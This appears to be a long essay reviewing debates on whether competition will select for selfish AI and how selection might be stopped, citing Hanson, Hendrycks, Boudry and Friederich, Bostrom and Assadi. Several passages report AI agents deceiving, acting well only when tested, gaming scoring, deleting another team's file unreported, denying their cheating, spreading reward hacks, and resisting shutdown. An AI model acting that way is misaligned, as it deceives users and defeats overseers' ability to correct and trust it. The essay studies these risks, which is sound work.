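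Some influences on the future do last. Useful inventions accumulate, although someone else would often have made them a little later. Cities, languages and constitutions last because they are hard to change, which also means that few people ever get the chance to change them. Savings can grow into a larger share of total wealth, because investment returns have exceeded economic growth through most of history. By far the most common way to influence the future, over billions of years, has been to have descendants. Hanson thinks this works because a world full of creatures like you adjusts to suit them.

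He is not entirely fatalist, since he still has a few suggestions for a future run by ordinary robots. Robot society may grow out of today's software, so someone who wants it to have decentralised security could promote that now. People who dislike the structure of that society could build strong political institutions to regulate it, with close monitoring and heavy penalties. If the gains from breaking the rules were large enough, regulation might have to be global.

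On this account, law is one of the better things to pass on to the future. But laws last because those who live under them benefit from keeping them, and in Hanson's future most of those living under the law would be machines.

### When the economy no longer needs people

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that law and property would keep protecting humans, even without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves humans, to the extent that it does, mostly because humans are extremely useful to economies, states and cultures. Kulveit concludes that we should expect these systems to serve humans less once human thinking stops being useful.

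The effects could reinforce one another. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from voters who pay little tax, and companies that dominate the economy can pay to shape policy and public opinion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the paper's point that culture has so far stayed within forms that keep people productive, and therefore alive, a limit that disappears when nobody needs human labour.

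Hanson's main counterevidence is how societies treat the old. He writes in Quillette that working adults could kill today's retirees and take their wealth, but that economists think they are stopped mainly by fear rather than kindness, both fear of punishment and fear that a first "grabby" revolution would make it easier for a second to target the winners. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that AIs may never unite against humans, much as clever people don't unite against everyone else.

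These are decent reasons to expect no sudden robbery, though Bostrom's doubt that the weak can hold property against far stronger neighbours also applies. They are weaker reasons to rule out a slow loss, because a state can take property legally through taxes, inflation or new rules about who may own what. The comparison with retirees is also weaker than it looks. Workers have reasons to protect retirees' property, because most expect to retire and many have retired parents. Hanson's emulations would have had similar reasons, since he expected retired emulations to become humans' allies in keeping the peace. An AI agent doesn't grow old, and today it has no savings of its own to protect.

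Hanson accepts that wealth might pass gradually to AIs even if everyone obeys the law. AIs may be more patient or more productive than humans, and agents who manage things their owners can't follow tend to take something for themselves, which economists call "agency rents". He says that research on these rents does not support the idea that they grow as the agent becomes cleverer than the owner. Humans might then live comfortably but no longer run civilisation. He observes that many critics find that unacceptable, even if AIs earned their positions under the same rules people follow now.

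The economist Tyler Cowen made a related reply to the disempowerment paper in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" he asked, crediting Hanson with seeing the point earlier. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks humanity has been in control, but Kulveit's argument depends only on the weaker claim that institutions have had to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content to get work out of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Hanson's retirement plan rests on the same assumption.

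In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks humans probably wouldn't survive such a process for long. He says all the known options seem horrible. Hanson might well agree that one of them, putting someone in charge, is horrible.

### The case against global control

In Lantz's account, Hanson tells Grace that his greatest fear is that humanity will succeed in stopping change. People would dislike where growth was leading and coordinate worldwide to prevent it. He thinks they have already done this with nuclear power, and could otherwise be using ten times as much energy. They would also have to keep everyone at home, because they could not control distant colonists. Civilisation would stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather have descendants with very different values fill something like a million galaxies.

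Hanson also objects that control would need a global government, which he thinks would be enormously dangerous and which people have little experience of running. He finds it implausible that anyone will ever learn to fix the values of AIs indefinitely, and expects that creatures whose values could never change would be impoverished. He says that if people in 1960 had insisted on settling what all future computers could be like, it would probably have gone badly, because they learned much of what they needed to know by building computers. Mowshowitz agrees about most of the dangers of global government but would accept them to avoid an AI that destroys everything good. Hanson is milder in Quillette, where he writes that a central power which allowed only widely approved changes "may be a proposal worth considering", though he denies that AI is the fundamental reason for it.

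In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations, because civilisation would then have a decent chance of going further, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year into that age. On these numbers, never having AI is thirty times as great a loss as the early extinction of biological humanity.

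Caplan replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that no number of emulations could make up for it. Hanson objected that he was hardly indifferent, since a tenth of a point is a "HUGE harm" on a scale that covers the value of the entire future. He also said that his values had no bearing on the quality of his book, which was about facts. The ratings do bear on his advice, since someone who gave the last future a 1 would find global control much more attractive. Hanson was also rating emulations, which he considers far more human than other AIs, so we can't infer from his ratings how he would rate a future that belonged to the descendants of today's agents.

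Grace asked about a compromise in which people delay change until they have more control over future values. Hanson thought a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. But his argument gives little reason not to delay. If the choice is between spreading across a million galaxies and slow decay, waiting a century would lose almost nothing, unless the controls that make people wait became permanent.

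Lantz remarks that Yudkowsky and Hanson both fear that civilisation could drift into a state it can never leave. Yudkowsky worries that a single AI might remake everything to suit itself, and Hanson worries that a government might not let anyone change.

### Cultural drift

In 2023 Hanson told Grace that his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be well adapted to their circumstances. He has since come to worry about the period before that happens, and explains why in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias. Individuals can try out new songs or tools, and good ones spread. But a whole culture shares its norms and marks of status, so one person can't easily vary them alone. They improve mainly when some cultures thrive and others fail. The world's cultures are less varied than they were a few centuries ago, fewer of them fail, and their norms change faster.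 Hanson concludes that norms are probably drifting away from what helps a society last.

Hanson blames this drift for falling birth rates, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. He estimates that the world has a little over half a century's worth of progress left at past rates. He later noticed that he had described the weaker selection and the loss of variety in his dreamtime essay but missed the faster change. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, the podcast host Daniel Faggella summarises Hanson's warning as saying that the present world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will replace it.

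Hanson thinks AI could rescue civilisation from this if it arrives in time. If digital minds could fully replace human workers, they would end the shortage of people. Wages near subsistence would bring back strong selection, since cultures of digital minds could again fail through poverty or war. Hanson is less sure about cultural variety, because cheap communication would push digital minds toward a single culture, though different groups might handle the move from human to digital workers differently.

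In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* Hanson adds that people who would never let capitalism reshape more of human life seem willing to let it shape AIs. He warns that people could still prevent this, either by loving AIs so much that they shield them from competition or by fearing them so much that they tie them to human culture by law. He counts cultural drift as a neglected downside of AI safety work, because an AI that has to share human norms will drift as those norms drift.

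A reader objected that Hanson was using "adaptive" in several senses. An AI culture might be good at making profits, or at spreading itself, without doing anything for humans, and the obvious next adaptation would be to cut humans out. This is a serious problem for the rest of Hanson's advice, because the retirement plan needs AIs to keep respecting the property of people who do no work. If AI cultures that honour human claims grow even slightly more slowly than those that don't, the selection Hanson wants would favour the ones that don't.

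By July 2026 Hanson had moved toward steering cultural change deliberately. In *The End Of Culture* he dismisses two ways of restarting cultural evolution as terrible or infeasible: a collapse back into the harsh world of centuries ago and a split into many isolated societies. He now thinks the most promising fixes would all replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. A reader replied on Overcoming Bias that a company can choose its leaders and goals, but a modern society can't easily decide who steers it or which values count as adaptation. Three years earlier, Hanson had told Mowshowitz that managing change deliberately would require a global government to enforce it.

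## Does competition favour selfish AI? Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply

Hanson's advice is much riskier if premise 3 is right and competition rewards traits that people don't value. Hendrycks argues for that premise at length. He expects selection to produce AIs that deceive people and gather power, so he accepts much of the fatalist's diagnosis. But he thinks people can still "escape and thwart Darwinian logic" and wants them to try.

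### Why selfish agents should win

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as a biologist would. Behaviour is selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at others' expense, even if the agent doesn't intend this. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread, even though lions know nothing about genes. An AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a human is. This definition is broad enough to cover much harmless behaviour. The worrying claim is the narrower one that selection favours deception and power-seeking.

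Hendrycks's main argument that competition favours selfish AI compares agents with tight and loose limits. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected, so it should earn more over many jobs. An agent that a business can't run without will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only seems useful will sell as well as a useful one if buyers can't tell them apart. Training can encourage agents to seem useful without being so, because human raters reward answers they believe are true, even when those answers are false.

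Meanwhile, managers check an agent's work closely at first, stop after months without a mistake, and then give it vaguer goals and access to bank accounts. Hendrycks expects companies and countries that keep tighter control to lose to those that don't.

Hendrycks thinks most of the reasons animals cooperate would not lead AIs to cooperate with humans. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, and advanced AIs would gain little from people. Kin selection favours relatives, and humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Groups whose members help each other can beat other groups, but a group of AIs might do better without slower human members. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI might decide that digital minds could produce more happiness than humans could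 from the same space and energy.

Hanson proposes that humans and robots share courts to keep reciprocity going after human labour has lost its value. Hendrycks's comparison of agents also assumes that customers can't tell an agent that never breaks the law from one that might. If they could, many might pay more for the law-abiding agent, since they could trust it with more.

### Hendrycks's countermeasures

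Some of Hendrycks's remedies apply to individual agents. Developers could train an AI to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. They could also add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and build tools to inspect what happens inside a model.

Hendrycks admits that all of these could fail. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests, and an AI that recognises a test could similarly behave well only when tested. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Aggressive people learned to behave when they might be caught, and still passed on their inclinations.

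Other remedies work on the whole population. Many AIs and people could form a "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, to restrain any AI that tried to dominate the rest. The Leviathan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people. Hendrycks also wants governments to regulate AI as they do aircraft, which need design approval before anyone flies in them.

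Hendrycks ends by asking for more safety research, no AI rights for several decades, and cooperation among companies and nations to "extinguish competitive pressures". Withholding rights conflicts with Hanson's advice to leave free any AIs that might resent slavery, but Hendrycks fears that early rights would take away people's power to decide which AIs spread. A coordination fatalist thinks the cooperation he asks for will never happen. Hendrycks points to arms-control treaties, and to several countries that gave up on nuclear weapons partly because other governments cooperated to stop their spread.

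### Breeding instead of natural selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs can meet the three minimal conditions for selection. They object that Hendrycks then switches to a narrower meaning of "selection". The three conditions hold whenever some variants leave more copies than others, for any reason. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild nature, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. When breeders choose, the same conditions can produce the opposite trait. Most dogs are gentle with people because breeders killed the ones that bit, or kept them from having puppies.

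The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, helps to show what is at issue. Let z be a trait, such as 1 for a deceptive agent and 0 for an honest one, and let w be the number of copies an agent leaves. If copies are faithful, the average of z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies. Deception spreads if deceptive agents leave more copies than honest ones. The equation is the same whether a market, a predator or a careful engineer causes the difference.

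Suppose deceptive agents win a fraction g more business in each generation, and developers catch and withdraw a fraction c of them. Deception then spreads only if

(1 + g)(1 − c) > 1.

If deception brings in 20% more business, developers must withdraw more than one in six deceptive agents to make deception rarer. If it brings in 5% more, withdrawing one in twenty is enough. Boudry and Friederich in effect expect developers to withdraw enough deceptive agents, while Hendrycks expects them to withdraw too few.

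Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because they mostly choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI models do qualify, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. They add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since breeders made some fighting dogs vicious on purpose and an army could do the same with AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the argument, Boudry (2025) replies that even hostile states want weapons that obey them.

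Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that competition determines which traits the breeders select. If a company chooses a more profitable agent over a safer one because its rivals would, he counts that as natural selection, regardless of who made the decision.

Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for customers, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Their other example, nuclear power, is weaker evidence that markets reward safety, because Boudry attributes its safety gains mainly to public fear of radiation. Regulators overrode competition there, and this had drawbacks, as in Assadi's account of the same industry.

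Aviation is also an unusually favourable case, because everyone hears about a crash and the victims include the airline's own customers, whereas an agent's lie may stay hidden and may hurt someone other than its owner. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. They point out that breeders succeeded for centuries without understanding genetics, though some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous. But Boudry and Friederich also quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This limit supports Hendrycks, because a breeder can't select against a tendency that an animal shows only when nobody is watching.

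They think this objection is close to circular, since an AI that hides selfish aims from its developers must already have some. But selection always starts from existing variation, and a few such agents might arise by accident in training. Their better reply is that evolution could be the cause only if concealed selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Their paper leaves aside "instrumental convergence", the separate argument, which doesn't depend on evolution, that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

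### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience selects among AI messages. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

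The table gives results for the second version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the same model before training exceeded 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that another AI model judged misleading or false.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
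| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. In absolute terms, the rate rose from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. When El and Zou described the audience using facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average.

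The sales results suggest that lying was mostly a by-product. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by about a third of a percentage point. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only about a third of a point of Llama's nearly six-point gain in sales. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or vague praise that the judge did not count as misleading. A seller who checked the pitches and discarded the false ones could therefore keep nearly all the extra sales. This supports Boudry and Friederich's argument, provided that sellers have a reason to check.

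Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But nobody in the experiment could return a product or sue, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims. OpenAI also acted somewhat like a breeder when its system blocked their attempt to train one of its models on election material, though the company had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

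### Cheating among models on sale

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

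Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Rates also varied among models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Competition has not pushed all these models to the same level of cheating, and two of the strongest developers sell models that rarely cheat. But one set of scores can't show whether competition favours more cheating or less. To detect selection, researchers would have to follow several generations of models and see whether those that cheat less gain customers. Cheating of this kind also tends to annoy customers, so developers have a commercial reason to remove it. They have less reason to remove deception that helps the customer but harms someone else, such as a misleading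 sales pitch.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with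 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is awkward for the domestication reply, because developers controlled which models existed and cheating spread anyway. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian when traits pass between lineages, as when companies copy each other's designs. But in Vaid's experiments, this mixing made cheating harder to remove. Breeders would have to control what agents read as well as choose which agents to copy. Still, the experiments tracked imitation within teams and did not test whether cheating models win more customers or leave more successors.

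### When nobody controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich concede that their reply fails if AIs go "feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. They would expect many generations of this to produce AIs that fight for dominance and resist being switched off. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army walling off a huge jungle where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to build more robots. Boudry writes that Hendrycks's paper made him take such scenarios more seriously. Friederich now worries less about evolution but still worries about other dangers from AI.

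None of the experiments described above comes close to this case, because people, or models imitating people, decided what counted as success, and no agent kept its earnings or paid for its own copies. They also can't show whether an advantage would last. Deception may be profitable while most agents are honest and buyers are trusting, but less so once buyers start checking. Under the growth formula, small differences are decisive only if they persist for many doublings.

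Boudry and Friederich doubt that AIs would evolve blindly even without supervision, because clever ones would plan their own development. Hendrycks expects this planning to make things worse. He argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that choose to value their own spread above everything else will outcompete those that also care about beauty or friendship. He calls this "fitness convergence".

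Boudry and Friederich also see natural selection weakening over the long term. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and people control much of that breeding. Birth and death rates have fallen in many countries, which weakens natural selection among humans too. Hanson's argument about fast-growing groups such as the Hutterites counts against this, and also applies to AIs that plan their own evolution. Those AIs could end selection through foresight only if they also stopped less restrained AIs from outgrowing them.

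## Can selection be stopped? Bostrom's single world authority and Assadi's three conditions

AIs that wanted to stop their own evolution would have to restrain every rival that preferred to grow. In 2004, Bostrom asked what people could do if competition were heading somewhere terrible. He argued that humanity may face the same problem as those AIs, and that only a single worldwide authority could solve it.

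Optimists can point to a long record of progress, from single cells to conscious minds. Bostrom replies that we would see such a record even if that progress had been very unlikely. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any intelligent observers would still live on one of the others and see a long record of progress in their past.

### What competition could remove

Both of Bostrom's bad futures can begin with emulations that copy themselves freely. In the first, minds hand over their thinking to specialised modules until no one is conscious. Modules that meet a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An emulation that insists on doing its own arithmetic has, in effect, a hobby. The hobby is harmless but uses resources, so over time emulations with hobbies lose to those without them.

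The result could be a rich and intricate society whose members feel nothing. Bostrom compares them to companies and states, which are complex but, most people assume, feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel. We close a company without guilt when it stops serving anyone. Bostrom would mourn only the loss of minds that can feel, and he does not object to minds that run on silicon.

This future depends on whether a mind's modules can be engineered to work well separately, which nobody knows yet. A mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that only whole minds of roughly human size work well. Bostrom accepts that possibility but sees no reason to count on it, because human minds developed under the limits of biological neurons, while software can copy modules at will and connect them much faster.

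The second future, of conscious but endless drudgery, would be less bad if the workers enjoyed it. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers against imagining themselves in the worker's place. Most people would hate a life of constant work without their loved ones, but an emulation might not. Even so, a world of contented workers would lack the friendship, art, sport and parenthood that Bostrom thinks give life much of its meaning.

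These things have survived until now, but Bostrom, like Hanson in the dreamtime essay, thinks today's conditions are unusually favorable to them. People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm or eggs they could. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave us a desire for sex and for raising children, but little interest in descendants as such. A population of emulations could double in days, so a welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy an income would soon go bankrupt, and few could then afford to spend time on unpaid activities.

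Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes "eudaemonic", from the Greek for flourishing. For these agents, being "outcompeted" could mean either dying out or holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth, and the difference matters for some of the proposed remedies.

### Two reasons for doing nothing

Bostrom uses his example of the plague to answer the argument that we should welcome the winners because the fitter deserve to inherit the world. He doubts many people would defend this idea openly, but suspects it survives in a vaguer form, as respect for the "natural order" or a feeling that might makes right.

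Others regret the outcome but think that the theory of evolution makes it unavoidable. They reason that if constant toil is fitter than a good life, those who live well must disappear. Bostrom answers that fitness depends on an agent's surroundings, which include laws, institutions and other people's attitudes. A change in the tax code, for example, may turn a winning trait into a losing one. Selection therefore has no fixed outcome, and people could in principle change what it rewards. This is a good reply to strict fatalism, but it doesn't show that people will cooperate, which Bostrom says would be necessary.

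Bostrom sees only two ways to use that cooperation. People could prevent fitness-maximising agents from arising, or they could change the rewards so that eudaemonic agents do well.

### Why prevention isn't enough

Careful checking could remove nearly all copying errors, but new kinds of agent can arise without such errors. Modules may behave unexpectedly in new combinations, and minds change as they learn, grow and meet new ideas. A society might have to ban personal experiment and social change altogether to rule this out. Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

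Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. They "would somehow have to disappear", and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

He keeps prevention as a supplement and suggests that laws might one day forbid building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. His argument counts against relying only on safeguards built into individual agents, such as Hendrycks's artificial conscience. If one developer leaves the conscience out and its agents grow faster, the agents that have one lose ground.

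### Changing what pays

Bostrom therefore prefers to change the rewards, by taxing the outsourcing of mental work to modules and subsidising minds that stay whole. People would still use modules where they brought the greatest benefit. A ban would be expensive, since the modules are more efficient. He wouldn't try to get rid of every agent that lacks an inner life. Robots that feel nothing could make eudaemonic agents richer, as other species benefit humans now, provided the robots didn't take over the eudaemonic agents' niche.

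The tax need not be large. In the earlier growth example, two lineages are equal in size, and one completes 95 doublings while the other completes 100. If both reinvest everything they earn, a 2.5% tax on the faster lineage's income, paid to the slower one, lets both complete 97.5, so neither gains on the other however long the competition lasts.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market would support eudaemonic lives without a subsidy, though an economist might argue that people who value such lives can pay for them, as they pay for holidays today.

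Property may not be safe, because more productive agents could rob the others or persuade governments to pass laws in their own favour. Even if existing property were perfectly protected, whoever reached unclaimed space first would get it.

Values may also drift. If a few eudaemonic agents in each generation lose interest in anything but growth, and fewer change in the other direction, the eudaemonic population shrinks even without theft. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests that an emulation that wants to alter itself first make a copy of itself with the power to undo the change.

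The last problem is free riding, since everyone who wants good lives to exist in the distant future can leave the expense to others.

Eudaemonic agents might survive even an open war over resources because, as Bostrom points out, some could join the winning side. If technology let allies bind themselves permanently, for example by scanning one another's minds, the survivors would be safe for good. But this alliance would itself be a worldwide authority, and people could set one up without fighting a war.

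### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

Bostrom calls such an authority a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful AI or a stable alliance of leading powers would qualify. Even a moral code might qualify if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else had reason to join.

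Bostrom argues that an authority smaller than a singleton, a single world authority, would not be enough, because the tax slows the growth of whoever imposes it. Suppose one country contains both lineages in equal amounts and taxes the faster one at 2.5%, while its neighbour contains only the faster lineage and has no tax. When the neighbour has completed 200 doublings, the first country has completed 195, so relative to their starting sizes it is 1/32 as large as its neighbour. The tax has stopped selection within the country, but selection continues between countries. Governments that foresaw this might drop the tax long before they fell behind. A singleton has no neighbour, so the tax would not put it at a competitive disadvantage.

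Space colonisation makes this harder because, in Hanson's account, threats from the centre can't reach distant settlers. Bostrom would give every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and he would delay large-scale settlement until this method was reliable. He calls this "at root a technical problem", but it's a very hard one, because a single disobedient lineage could restart the competition.

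### A change that nobody chose

Assadi uses the spread of farming to show that competition can transform human life without anyone deciding that it should. Stone Age people had no way to agree worldwide to remain foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the choice. The evidence about what people wanted is indirect, and Assadi concedes in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that early farmers left no memoirs saying they would rather not have farmed.

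Whether a future counts as evolutionary depends on what people would have chosen beforehand. Selection changes preferences, so the eventual inhabitants will probably approve of their world whatever it is like. Competition that people set up on purpose, as in elections and regulated markets, doesn't count, and neither does a negotiated compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied.

Assadi describes two ways to arrive at such a future. If technology stops advancing, the practices that compete best at that level of technology may spread everywhere and stay. Or competition may change what the powerful want before anyone gains control of the future, so that whoever gains it acts on those changed values.

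Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could stop selection. A world government could forbid practices that are profitable but unwanted. Separate states or groups could agree to restrain themselves, which Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. None of these guarantees success. A world government, for example, might allow the practices that people feared.

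### World government

Political units have grown from foraging bands to states of more than a billion people, and Bostrom thinks the trend makes an eventual singleton more likely than not. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, because if it dissolved after a million years, its successors could compete for most of the time that Earth remains habitable.

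States might create a single world authority voluntarily, but today's international bodies have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it judges to be building weapons. Assadi warns against looking only at existing institutions. Someone in the year 600 who wondered which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persians and the Byzantines, and missed the rise of Islam.

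Conquest is the other route. By Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar jump could take a country that starts at 15%, roughly the position of the United States or China, to 95%. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, explores how the leading AI country could come to control more than 99%. Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would dominate the economy. Unless the race for space is winner-takes-all, though, it would do more to help a dominant country stay ahead than to help a country become dominant.

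Several countries might also speed up at about the same time, leaving the balance of power much as it was. And a richer country can't always conquer a poorer one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul.

### Coordination without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that only a state can keep people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing private ownership. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had protected shared resources without a state. In Assadi's favourite example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The system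 needed no police, because anyone who cheated had to take a spot from a colleague who was expecting to use it.

Selection among AI agents lacks this feature. A developer that strips its agents of everything except the drive to work takes no particular person's spot, and its rivals may not notice until they lose customers. Larger groups can sometimes coordinate too, as states did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

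Assadi borrows the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why even rational states fail to reach bargains that would benefit both. One reason is that they may hold secrets. For example, the United States can't easily prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without revealing things that would help an attacker. Another reason is that they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the other offers it 60% of the disputed territory. That territory would make the stronger side even stronger, and it could demand the rest next year.

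New technology might help with both problems. Cryptography could let a state prove one fact about its weapons while hiding the others. Countries could also deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Assadi mentions a precedent in the Hear This Idea interview. After the Iranian revolution, the United States and Iran set up a joint commission to settle claims out of frozen Iranian assets, and Assadi thinks it resolved more than 90% of the claims. More speculatively, rivals might jointly build robots that would enforce an agreement even if either side later regretted it.

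The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, shows what could go wrong with the robots. Entrants had to write software for checking whether an object was a real nuclear warhead, so that inspectors could confirm that a country was dismantling its weapons. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers but accept fakes. The winning program altered how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a bomb. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such tricks by reading each other's code. Assadi isn't persuaded, because AIs that resemble today's neural networks may understand their own workings about as poorly as we understand our brains.

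Coordination also gets easier if people have less to fight over. Someone with $1,000 might risk death for a 60% chance of another $1,000, but someone with a billion dollars has far less reason to gamble for a second billion. As the world gets richer, people should more often prefer a bargain to a fight. Assadi cautions that this depends on present-day human psychology, which could change. Selection would probably make agents harder to satisfy, since an agent that never has enough will outgrow one that is easily satisfied.

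People might also come to want the same things. Many political disagreements are partly about facts, such as how a tax affects employment, and better evidence could settle the factual part. If there are also moral facts, people might eventually discover them and agree. Assadi said on the podcast that this moral convergence seems unlikely in real life.

### Strong defence

Strong defence makes agreement unnecessary. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, foragers there kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland. Something similar might happen in space, because the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach in tens of billions of years. Nobody knows whether mature technology will favour defence before then. A community would also have to compete well until it was safe, and some agents might do that by delaying their spending.

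This condition challenges Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can stop selection, but only for one of his two senses of "outcompeted", which are dying out and shrinking as a share of the whole. A well-defended country can tax its fast growers without fear of invasion, so it needn't die out. But defending its territory doesn't help it claim more, so its share would still shrink if others expanded faster. Strong defence is therefore enough for someone who only wants good lives to continue somewhere, but it isn't enough for Bostrom.

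### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability can't be lower than the chance that all three fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the first two).

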